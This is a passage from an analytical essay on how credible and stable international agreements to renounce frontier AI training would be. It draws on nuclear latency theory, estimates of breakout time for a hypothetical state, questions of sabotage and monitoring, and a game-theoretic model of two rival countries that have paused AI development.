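They reached this figure in two ways. First, they assumed that the government would spend 0.8 per cent of GDP a year, the share NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme. Three years of this spending, at about $244 billion a year, would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Second, they projected Nvidia's American sales and assumed that the project would obtain most of the chips. The project would then have 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the speed assumed for Estmark's chips, 27 million chips would take under three hours to finish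 Estmark's forbidden run.

The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it, with help from DPA orders that give the project priority for equipment. They also suggest that the government could use the DPA to requisition power from nearby plants. The Act's power to take property has expired, so the government would have to rely on the less certain allocation power.

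The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and it mostly leaves aside how hard it would be to get companies to hand over their chips. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply.

Most of the 27 million chips did not exist in 2025, so the headline figure mainly counts chips still to be built, not a reserve. They also find that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which they consider worth about a year of progress. This smaller figure is a better guide to latency, because after a renunciation a government could get that gain from chips already installed, without any construction that satellites could detect. However, the scattered data centres would need good connections, and their owners would have to agree or be compelled to take part.

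### Four hard cases

**A foreign-owned data centre.** Suppose an American company builds a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents in Velland, which has no large cluster of its own. Velland's police could occupy the building in an afternoon. If the chips still worked, breakout would take 11 months instead of 21, the same as if Velland had rented them. But the owner could wipe the machines remotely before the police reached the control room, and the United States could cut off spare parts and software. A hardware lock that needs a regularly renewed licence would also make the seizure much less useful.

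**Staff who can leave.** During the Pentagon dispute, outside commentators speculated that some Anthropic employees would resign if the company gave in, according to Fortune (2026). The company did not give in, so this was never tested. American law could not have forced them to stay, and a French or Chinese requisition could force people to keep working without making them inventive. But a government might need only a few dozen of them, and generous pay or a real emergency would probably persuade that many to stay. Neighbouring states should therefore not count on a mass resignation.

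**Weights held abroad.** Estmark's company might keep its only copy of a model in another country. Sending a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours, so distance alone does little to keep it from the government. Protection depends on who can unlock the file. If anyone in Estmark has the keys, the government can pressure that person. If only a foreign trustee has them, Estmark has no quick way to get the weights, though its engineers would still know how they trained the model.

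Estmark's company could sign its own contract with the body that runs the agreement, promising to stop frontier work even if Estmark withdrew. It would have reason to keep that promise if breaking it would mean losing foreign customers and chips. But its government could order it to break the contract. The Defense Production Act (DPA) shields companies from damages for obeying an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this shield among the few provisions that do not lapse with the rest of the Act. Foreign courts and suppliers could ignore the shield, so a government would find it harder to release a company with large assets abroad from its promise than one that operated only at home.

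### Binding companies and counting their assets

A promise that covered only a government's own projects would restrict little frontier work, since companies do nearly all of it. Estmark's agreement forbids large training runs by anyone on its territory, but Estmark's company could still rent chips in Velland and train there. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by requiring members to forbid banned work by people and companies on their territory, and to apply their criminal law against such work to their citizens abroad. An AI agreement could copy both rules and extend the second to companies and their subsidiaries.

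Each state would then need domestic law to enforce its promise. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) lists American powers that might help, including export controls and conditions on federal funding, but concludes that robust oversight of frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. A ban on training such models would surely need it too. The United States could therefore sign the agreement in good faith and still be unable to bind its companies until Congress acted.

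Companies could also join the agreement as parties. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. They argue that companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. Those incentives are weaker for a renunciation, which requires a company to give up its best future product, than for a standard that lets everyone keep selling. Company signatures should therefore supplement the state's promise rather than replace it.

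An asset counts towards a state's latency if the state could use it in time, whoever owns it. A cautious neighbour would therefore count every large data centre on Estmark's soil, including foreign-owned ones, and every chip abroad that Estmark's companies can operate from home. Suppose Estmark hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents, 40,000 of them foreign-owned, and its own companies have another 50,000 overseas. The total is 100,000 by territory, 110,000 by ownership, and 150,000 if the neighbour counts everything within Estmark's reach. The neighbour could reduce the last figure if a host country had agreed to cut off the overseas chips, or if locks made the foreign-owned ones useless after a seizure.

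This method counts some chips twice, once for the state where they stand and once for the state whose company runs them. Double counting would be a mistake in a world total, but it is appropriate when estimating breakout time because either state might use the chips. The choice of method makes little difference for Estmark. Having 150,000 chips instead of 100,000 would shorten the forbidden run from 29 days to 19, in a breakout lasting six months. The choice matters much more for Velland, which would look ten months further from a frontier model if its neighbours left out the American data centre.

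## Why retained capability makes a promise harder to believe

Estmark's neighbours can count its chips and still not know whether to trust it, because it could build a frontier model within six months of changing its mind. Political scientists have studied this problem from the point of view of the state with the capability, asking how it can benefit from being close to building a nuclear bomb. Such a state has to threaten to build the bomb while also promising restraint, and whatever strengthens the threat tends to make the promise harder to believe.

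### Volpe's trade-off

Tristan Volpe, one of the scholars who proposed the AI cartel, studies compellence, the use of pressure to make another state do something it otherwise would not. His *Atomic Leverage* (2017) examines states that demanded concessions from the United States and hinted that they might otherwise build nuclear weapons. Such a state has to convince Washington that it could and would build a bomb if refused, and that it won't if it gets what it wants. Washington can ignore a state with a few physicists and no plant, because the threat isn't credible. If the state has nearly finished a weapon, Washington doesn't believe the promise to stop, because it expects to face a bomb even if it makes the concessions.

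*Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) argues that there is a "sweet spot" at the point where a state can produce fissile material, and that capability beyond it brings diminishing returns. Each further step towards a bomb makes it harder for the state to promise convincingly that it won't build one. Nuclear programmes also become harder to redirect as they mature. Japan, for example, was unable to stop reprocessing after 2011.

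Japan is also one of Volpe's cases. During the Cold War, Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Japanese officials threatened to keep their civil nuclear programme free of international restrictions unless the United States cooperated. The United States returned Okinawa in 1972, and Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty four years later. The order of events fits Volpe's theory, but the United States also wanted to keep its bases and a friendly government in Japan, so the nuclear threat may have mattered less than it seems.

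North Korea, an enemy of the United States, used the same tactic. In the early 1990s it threatened to make plutonium for weapons unless it received help with energy. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. When American officials later confronted it with evidence of a secret enrichment programme, it bargained for concessions again. By then its promises were much less credible, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

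### Why a sacrifice may not reassure

Estmark mainly faces the second half of Volpe's problem, because it isn't trying to extract anything. That half gets harder as capability grows, and a simple model (not Volpe's) shows why.

Suppose the neighbours cannot tell whether Estmark is sincere or plans to cheat. Being trusted is worth *W* to Estmark in either case. If it plans to cheat, it also expects to gain *G(k)* from breaking out with the capability *k* that it has kept. To earn trust, Estmark makes some sacrifice, which costs it *s* if it is sincere and *d* if it is deceiving them. The sacrifice is informative only if a sincere state would make it and a deceiver would not:

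*s* ≤ *W* and *d* > *W* + *G(k)*, so *d* − *s* > *G(k)*

Giving up money alone cannot meet this condition, because it costs a deceiver no more than it costs a sincere state, and the deceiver has more to gain from being trusted. A useful sacrifice has to harm a deceiver more than it harms a sincere state, and the difference has to grow with *k*, because more chips and staff make a breakout faster and more likely to succeed.

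### Fuhrmann's theory of deterrence without weapons

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) examines whether nuclear latency can also deter attacks. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if it also conveys "And if you stop I won't".

A latent state can deter in several ways. It can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977. It can threaten to build one and then use it, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by delayed attack. Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has one, which is deterrence by doubt.

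Fuhrmann sees three obstacles to deterring an attack with the ability to build a bomb, each with a partial remedy. The first is that the punishment comes late, so an attacker may not think that far ahead, or may expect to win before the bomb is ready. A working enrichment or reprocessing plant helps by shortening the delay and serving as a warning. Countries have needed about ten years on average to produce significant amounts of fissile material, so a state that already has a plant has a long head start.

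A state that carries out the threat must also pay for an expensive weapons programme and risk sanctions, and it can carry out the threat only once. Others will therefore believe the threat only when the stakes are high. When Russian aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build a bomb in response.

The last obstacle is that latency can provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered bombing another state's nuclear plants. Rivals may also race to build their own weapons. The remedy is visible restraint, such as joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding explosives or test-site work that has no civil use.

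*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) tests the theory on several outcomes, including fatal disputes, crises and American troop deployments. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) describes one of the tests in more detail. It covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. The test uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a pair's voting after one rival gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change in similar pairs over the same years.

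When a newly latent state was not racing for a bomb, its policies and its rival's became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, and the effect lasted at least six years. When it was racing, their policies became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Unrestrained latent states deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

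These results depend on how Fuhrmann classified each programme. He counts a programme as unrestrained if leaders have decided to build the bomb, give the effort high priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. These criteria describe what the state was doing, whereas the theory concerns what its rivals believed. Fuhrmann acknowledges the gap and notes that even officials of one country can disagree about another's aims. He considers the statistics secondary to the book's case studies. Hindsight may also have influenced the classifications, because a race for the bomb is easier to recognize once a state has built one.

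### The case against latent deterrence

Mehta and Whitlark concluded in 2017 that nuclear latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". In their data, latent states were no less likely than others to become targets of violent disputes and no better at extracting concessions, but they were more likely to face American sanctions. Fuhrmann and Tkach's preliminary result had suggested that latent states were less likely to be targeted in disputes.

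Differences in the plant data alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom (2024) used Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset and, like Mehta and Whitlark, found no effect on whether a state became a target.

Some of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. Fuhrmann and Tkach looked at all military disputes, including threats and shows of force, while Mehta and Whitlark looked only at violent ones. Sanctions are different again, because the same fear of a nuclear bomb might make a government hesitate to attack a latent state but lead it to impose sanctions. The period matters too, since the United States made little systematic use of sanctions against nuclear programmes before the 1970s.

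The choice of comparison group may matter more. States that build enrichment plants often have dangerous neighbours, so they would face more disputes than the average country even if the plants protected them. Jones and colleagues compared countries year by year. Fuhrmann's later test handles this problem better because it compares the same pair of rivals before and after one of them gains latent capability.

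Averaging over restrained and unrestrained programmes could also hide real effects. The midpoints of Fuhrmann's ranges for voting are a gain of 10 per cent with restraint and a loss of 21 per cent without it. If about a third of the programmes were unrestrained, they would cancel out, and a study that did not account for intentions would find no effect.

Fuhrmann's explanation seems more plausible, though it relies on the weakest part of the data, the coding of intentions. The disagreement matters less for a renunciation, because both sides find that latency brings trouble when others doubt a state's restraint, and Estmark's neighbours cannot reliably check its motives.

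### Iran as a test

In 2005 Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani predicted that once the country had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbours would see that attacking it "would be foolhardy". Twenty years later Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in about a week. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants anyway in June 2025, and further strikes followed in 2026.

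Being close to a bomb did not protect Iran from attack, and neither did spreading its programme over at least five known sites, one of them deep under a mountain, although under Fuhrmann's theory dispersal should discourage attackers. Iran was also attacked even though American intelligence had concluded that it was not building a weapon. Restraint therefore does little to protect a state unless the governments that might attack it believe that the restraint is real.

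The strikes cannot show which theory is right, because Iran's intentions were in dispute. Two months before the first attack, Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, judged that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but that some American and Israeli officials thought it was determined to build a bomb. On that view, Iran's deterrence failed because others did not believe in its restraint. Volpe's explanation would be that Iran had gone past the sweet spot, while Mehta and Whitlark could answer that latency invites coercion at any level.

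Separating these explanations would require a state that was as close to a bomb as Iran and had the same enemies, but whose restraint nobody doubted. Japan has plutonium and a reputation for restraint, but it is also protected by the United States, which was hostile to Iran. Iran was also in conflict with Israel for reasons besides its nuclear program.

Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when both programmes were far less advanced than Iran's, so we also can't tell from the strikes how far from a bomb a state must stay to be safe from attack. The attacks of 2025 also damaged the evidence that any later promise would depend on. With the inspectors gone, Iran would now find it harder to prove its restraint even if it wanted to.

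### What others could see of an AI programme

None of these nuclear studies deals with AI programmes, so applying their arguments to AI is inference. One of Fuhrmann's obstacles almost disappears for AI, because a frontier model earns money, whereas building a bomb earns a state nothing and may bring sanctions, and because a state can stop and restart AI development more than once. Estmark's neighbours would therefore readily believe that it might resume, even if it had fewer chips and a weaker team. Its promise not to resume is harder to believe, so the AI sweet spot, if there is one, probably lies well below the capability Estmark has on the day it signs.

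The neighbours would also have to know how close Estmark is to a frontier model, and nuclear history suggests that states judge this by what they can see. In the early 1980s Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina. Other governments worried about Argentina, which had an active enrichment programme, but Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone worried about a Belgian bomb. States could easily make a similar mistake with AI. A construction site in Velland might alarm its neighbours more than Estmark's running data centres, even though Velland would be 21 months from a frontier model and Estmark only six.

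AI capability has no marker as clear as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. A cluster large enough to finish the forbidden run in a month is visible, but it could equally belong to an ordinary cloud business, and better methods would soon make a much smaller cluster sufficient. A published model close to the frontier proves that a team can train one, but a state could keep such a model secret. A large cluster is probably the best marker for the first year or two, but after that a growing number of states would be capable without one.

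Better methods could also move Estmark past any sweet spot even if it did nothing, whereas an enrichment plant that stays the same size leaves its owner about as far from a bomb as before. Reassurances that were adequate when the agreement was signed would soon be inadequate.

In Fuhrmann's theory, a restrained state gives up deterrence by doubt because others become confident that it has no bomb. Estmark might be unable to give up this deterrence, because a secret model fits on one drive and no inspector can prove that the drive doesn't exist. Some neighbours might then treat Estmark with more caution, but others might be more inclined to act against it.

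### Sabotage as the counterpart of a preventive strike

Such action might be sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond to any state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its projects, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect fear of sabotage to discourage such bids, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

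They were writing about a race, but the idea could also support a renunciation. If Estmark expected its neighbours to wreck a forbidden training run, it would have less to gain from attempting one. In the model above, *G(k)* would fall while *k* stayed the same, so the promise would become more believable without Estmark giving up any chips.

The neighbours would have little time to sabotage the run, however. States that bomb nuclear sites tend to do so before the plants are operating, partly because an attack on a working reactor could spread radiation. Saboteurs of an AI project would have to act before the run ended, because Estmark could copy the finished weights to other countries within hours. The run takes 29 days and looks like a permitted one for the first three, which leaves 26 days to identify it and stop it. The neighbours would have more time if they acted during the experiments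 beforehand, but the evidence would be much weaker then.

A mild attack might also achieve little. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a cyberattack that only stopped the machines might delay the run by a few days. Destroying the chips would work far better, but Estmark's hospitals and banks depend on the same data centres. Attackers could be more willing to strike a data centre than a reactor because they wouldn't have to fear radiation. The danger of attack already affects planning, as the Emirates' review of their Abu Dhabi campus showed.

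The greatest problem is probably false alarms. Suppose one in twenty states under an agreement is secretly breaking out, and a warning system catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 such states, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48. If every flagged state were attacked, more than half of the attacks would hit states that were complying.

A sincere Estmark that feared sabotage might scatter its chips, move some underground or keep spares abroad. A state preparing to break out would do the same. The threat of sabotage could therefore make honest states look guilty, unless they could prove their innocence before anyone acted.

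### Signals that could make restraint believable

The best signals are those that would set back a deceiver much more than a sincere state. The table applies this test to steps Estmark might take. The delays come from the earlier estimates of its breakout time, and the other entries are judgements.

| Step | Cost if Estmark is sincere | Extra cost if it plans to cheat | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
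| Admit inspectors and log all large runs | Some loss of secrecy | High, because they may catch the run | Yes, at known data centres |
| Fit chips with locks that only a foreign body can renew | Dependence on that body | High, as long as the locks hold | Yes, for declared chips |
| Disband the frontier training team | Moderate, since its main work is now illegal | About five months' delay | Poorly |
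| Sell half the chips | Large loss of income | One to three months' delay | Yes |
| Delete the weights of its best model | Loss of a product | None, if it keeps a secret copy | No |

Selling chips is the most visible of these steps, but it is one of the less useful for judging whether Estmark is sincere. A sincere Estmark would lose half its computing business, while a deceptive one would still be only seven to nine months from a frontier model. Disbanding the team would add more delay and harm the civilian economy less, but engineers who had officially left could keep meeting or return within weeks.

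Avoiding work that has no civil use helps nuclear states show restraint. It offers less reassurance in AI because so little AI work lacks a civil use. Estmark could refrain from keeping idle chips or rehearsing runs just below the limit, but its companies might have commercial reasons to do both. A state that intended to deceive could also refrain from both without losing much time.

Signing a treaty proves little by itself. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later left it. Inspections are more convincing because they burden a sincere state comparatively little and could expose a deceiver, which makes them the step most likely to satisfy *d* − *s* > *G(k)*. But they provide evidence about the government that admits them, not its successors, so Estmark's neighbours would have reason to ask for reductions in capability even if they fully trusted the people who signed.

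## Whether latency on all sides keeps an agreement stable

Estmark's neighbours have chips and engineers too. If they caught Estmark training a forbidden model, they could go back to building frontier models themselves, and Estmark would lose much of what it had hoped to gain. Latency might keep an agreement stable if all sides have it. Nuclear strategists have argued about this idea since 1946, usually when discussing a world that had abolished nuclear weapons.

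### Weaponless deterrence

Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which warned that countries might seize civil nuclear plants for weapons. The report proposed spreading internationally owned plants among nations. A government that seized the plants on its soil would know that others could do the same, so it could not expect a lasting advantage.

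Jonathan Schell developed the idea, called weaponless deterrence, in a 1984 book, *The Abolition*. Schell argued that people cannot forget how to build nuclear weapons, so if a state broke an abolition treaty, its rivals would rebuild their own arsenals. The state would foresee this and have no reason to cheat, since cheating would only restore the old balance of terror. Schell concluded that the treaty should let states prepare to rearm, up to a defined level of readiness, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". A later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, added that if a great power such as Russia broke the treaty, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

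Under the "virtual arsenals" that Michael Mazarr proposed in 1997, states would stay much closer to having a bomb. They would take their weapons apart but keep the warheads, missiles and guidance systems, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. The United States has adopted a milder version of this idea. In its 2010 nuclear review, the government expected modernized weapons plants to let it keep fewer spare warheads. But the country still has a large arsenal, so its experience cannot show whether plants alone would deter anyone.

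### The race to rebuild

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, agrees that states cannot abolish the ability to rebuild, but draws the opposite conclusion. Abolition would not rule out a major war. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before the war ended. A government that expected such a war would hurry to rearm, because it would have to assume that its enemies were secretly doing the same. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer. The first state to succeed would have a brief monopoly, which it could use to bomb its rivals' weapons plants or demand their surrender. Schelling expected "a nervous world" in which states, foreseeing this, would keep plans for rearming ready to carry out at once and prepare to strike each other's plants.

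Charles Glaser made a similar argument about "the instability of small numbers". According to *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (Sagan, 2009), he argued that states would race to rearm in a crisis, and that the winner could use its weapons with less fear of retaliation. A few hidden bombs could be decisive against a rival with none, though they hardly matter to one with hundreds. For this reason the strategist Herman Kahn valued the ability to rearm quickly because it would discourage cheating on arms limits, but thought complete disarmament would be hopelessly unstable.

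The political scientist Kenneth Waltz objected that deterrence would arrive too late. An aggressor could seize a city before its victim had rebuilt any weapons. Once both sides had rearmed, the victim would have to risk nuclear war to get the city back.

Defenders of weaponless deterrence have replied in several ways. Mazarr thought it very unlikely that states would plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is unconvinced, because the state that reassembled its weapons first would have a strong reason to strike before its rival caught up. Bruce Blair argued that once both sides had some forces on alert, those forces would steady the rest of the crisis. Ford responds that if ready weapons steady a crisis, it is hard to see why states should dismantle them. Bollfrass (2009) argues in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling relies too heavily on the idea that a handful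 of weapons is enough to rule the world.

Sagan sees the possibility of rearmament as both a danger and a source of stability. Michael Quinlan, a British nuclear strategist, had objected that weaponless deterrence would need "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that nobody should count on. Sagan replies that a world with many nuclear arsenals needs such wisdom even more, and that mistakes would do less harm in a disarmed world. Sagan also argues, as Glaser did first, that states without nuclear weapons would take small violations more seriously because they could no longer rely on their own arsenals for protection.

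Schell and Schelling were partly describing different situations. Schell considered a state deciding in peacetime whether to cheat, while Schelling considered governments that fear a war. Latency could deter cheating in peacetime and still drive governments to race to rearm when they fear war. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall, 2007) argues that nuclear states cannot reliably bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict. In either situation, stability depends on whether the other states can respond before the first to rearm gains a decisive advantage, and whether their weapons plants survive long enough for them to do so.

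These arguments were made about nuclear weapons, not AI. Estmark's agreement resembles arms limits more than abolition, because everyone keeps models up to the limit and can use them for defence. That should make a small violation less dangerous. But nobody knows how large a lead in AI would let a state disarm its rivals, whereas Schelling could assume that a few nuclear bombs might be enough.

### A game between two paused rivals

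Gan, an economist, examines the question of timing with a model of two countries that have paused frontier AI. One leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their systems more capable but continue safety research, and either can secretly start advancing again. The payoffs are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
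| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These figures combine what each country values with the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy it all. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are therefore:

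- Cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses payoffs in the same order (4, 3, 2 and 0) to describe how advocates of an AI race see the world. It rejects this view, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit and that winning may not bring domination. If governments came to agree that breakout was worth less than cooperation, an agreement would need no deterrence. Gan's model covers the harder case, in which cheating is tempting.

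### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough

Suppose the other country discovers a breakout in time with probability *p* and responds by restarting its own programme. The cheater then gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, which means *p* ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.32

A state that cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with cooperating, but one that is caught in time loses 1.5. Because the loss is about twice the gain, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

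But a government that tried anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. This level of monitoring deters only a government that makes the same calculation with roughly the same payoffs. A reckless government, or one that valued control more highly, might still try.

The chance of detection depends on how intensively inspectors look and how long they have. If they detect secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause *w* is 12 months, so *m* must be at least about 0.032, a rate at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

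Monitoring costs each country 27 times *m*. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to have the required 32 per cent chance. If they have less time, effective monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring as deterring cheating does at the start, and more than three times as much as either country would pay for. With these payoffs, countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating but not enough to make a breakout likely to fail.

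### The shrinking response window

Gan measures the response window from the first day of secret work, so it includes the time needed to detect the breakout. If the follower breaks out, the window equals the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, Gan sets the restart time to zero.

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because much of its earlier progress came from the leader. At the start of the pause, 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

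Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their civilian AI services can use them. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute, so it catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | *m* needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating after monitoring costs |
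|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Catch-up time falls below the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on voluntary compliance no longer sustains the agreement.

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is only about 3.4 months and cooperation remains possible until month 31.8. By then the follower wouldn't have enough time left in the planned 36-month pause to catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A joint commitment to safety research, checked by inspectors, would extend cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

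In this model, the window shortens because compute grows. A freeze on new chips would keep the model's catch-up time constant, but in practice it could still shorten as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

The model also casts doubt on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's hope that an even balance would bring stability. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement could never start. Between equally capable countries, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a short lead isn't decisive. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it cannot start.

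The best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind the American models on sale, so the United States and China may be closer than Gan's two countries.

### Restarting as the penalty

In Gan's model, detection deters cheating only because the other country can respond. If inspectors caught every breakout but the compliant country could not restart, the cheater would still get 3.2. The penalty therefore comes from the compliant country's latency, as it comes from factories in Schell's scheme.

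The threat to restart also has to be credible. It is credible under Gan's main payoffs, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. But whether it is credible depends on how dangerous a race would be.

Gan also runs the game with risks taken from the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause has a 2.3 per cent chance. At these risks, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 the window has become too short.

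In a milder version, a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement holds for only about three days.

The governments most frightened of an AI race have the most reason to sign an agreement, but they may also be the least willing to restart AI development when someone cheats. That would make it harder to rely on latency to enforce the agreement.

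Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader takes longer to restart. It ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9 if the leader needs one month, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. By the same arithmetic, a leader that needed more than about five months could not sustain the agreement even on its first day. A state that gives up its latency to reassure its neighbours therefore also gives up its means of punishing them. Estmark could return its data centres and research team to frontier work in about a month, but Velland would first have to spend 16 months building a data centre, so its threat to restart would deter nobody.

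Even if latency on all sides helps keep an agreement stable, it doesn't follow that every country should keep as much as possible. If both countries made cuts that added three months each to the follower's catch-up time and the leader's restart time, the response window would stay the same. Cuts would lengthen the window if they slowed a secret programme more than an open restart. Keeping all large clusters under inspection might do this, since a cheater would have to avoid them while a state responding openly could use them immediately.

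### If only one side can restart

Gan doesn't cover the case where the leader keeps its chips and staff while the follower gives up its own, but the payoffs show what would happen. The follower could neither cheat nor punish the leader for cheating. It would expect the leader to break out, which would give the leader 3.2 and the follower 0.6. Since the follower gets 1.0 from a race, it would refuse to sign. Better monitoring would not change that decision, because the follower could not act on the evidence.

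The agreement would need another penalty, such as sanctions or a promise by a third country to restart on the follower's behalf. Nuclear strategists disagree about whether such a promise would work. Ford reports that Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought former nuclear powers able to rebuild their weapons could protect allies that could not. Waltz thought no ally would believe such a promise, since many had doubted American guarantees even when thousands of warheads backed them.

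A smaller imbalance can also shorten an agreement. Cooperation ends at month 10.8 if the leader would win 55 per cent of strategic control in a race instead of half, and at month 2.9 if it would win 60 per cent. The follower then has less to gain from cooperating, so it is more tempted to break out. Unequal latency could easily produce such an imbalance. Sagan expects former nuclear states to be "more latent" than others because of their expertise and experience, and the same would apply to countries whose engineers have trained frontier models.

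The case for mutual latency is strongest for the United States and China, because each could seriously disrupt the other's plans by restarting. It is weaker for Estmark, whose return to frontier AI would hardly worry a major power that had cheated.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan invented the payoffs in the model and acknowledges that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control. The six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of real countries. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9, but doubling the scenario's 18-month period of rapid AI progress moves the end only to month 19.1. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore more reliable than any particular date.

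It is also unclear whether the follower's breakout would be decisive. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader after a year. But the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6, because once the follower is ahead it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace.

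The game therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Having the world's best AI for two years probably would be valuable, since a state could use it to find weaknesses in its rivals' computer systems. But if all that matters is who reaches the final level first, the follower gains little by cheating, and the greater danger is a breakout by the leader. Gan assumes a fixed 12-month window for responding to a leader's breakout instead of deriving one. If growing compute shortened that window too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

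The model also leaves out much of what worried Schelling. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and neither country attacks the other's data centres. In reality, a false alarm could start a race that nobody wanted, and a cheater could sabotage its rival's chips before they were back in use. Even without these dangers, Gan's game can end in a race, because a country that expects the other to advance does best by advancing too, however good the monitoring. Mutual latency is therefore least likely to prevent a race in a crisis, when governments are most likely to expect the worst of each other.

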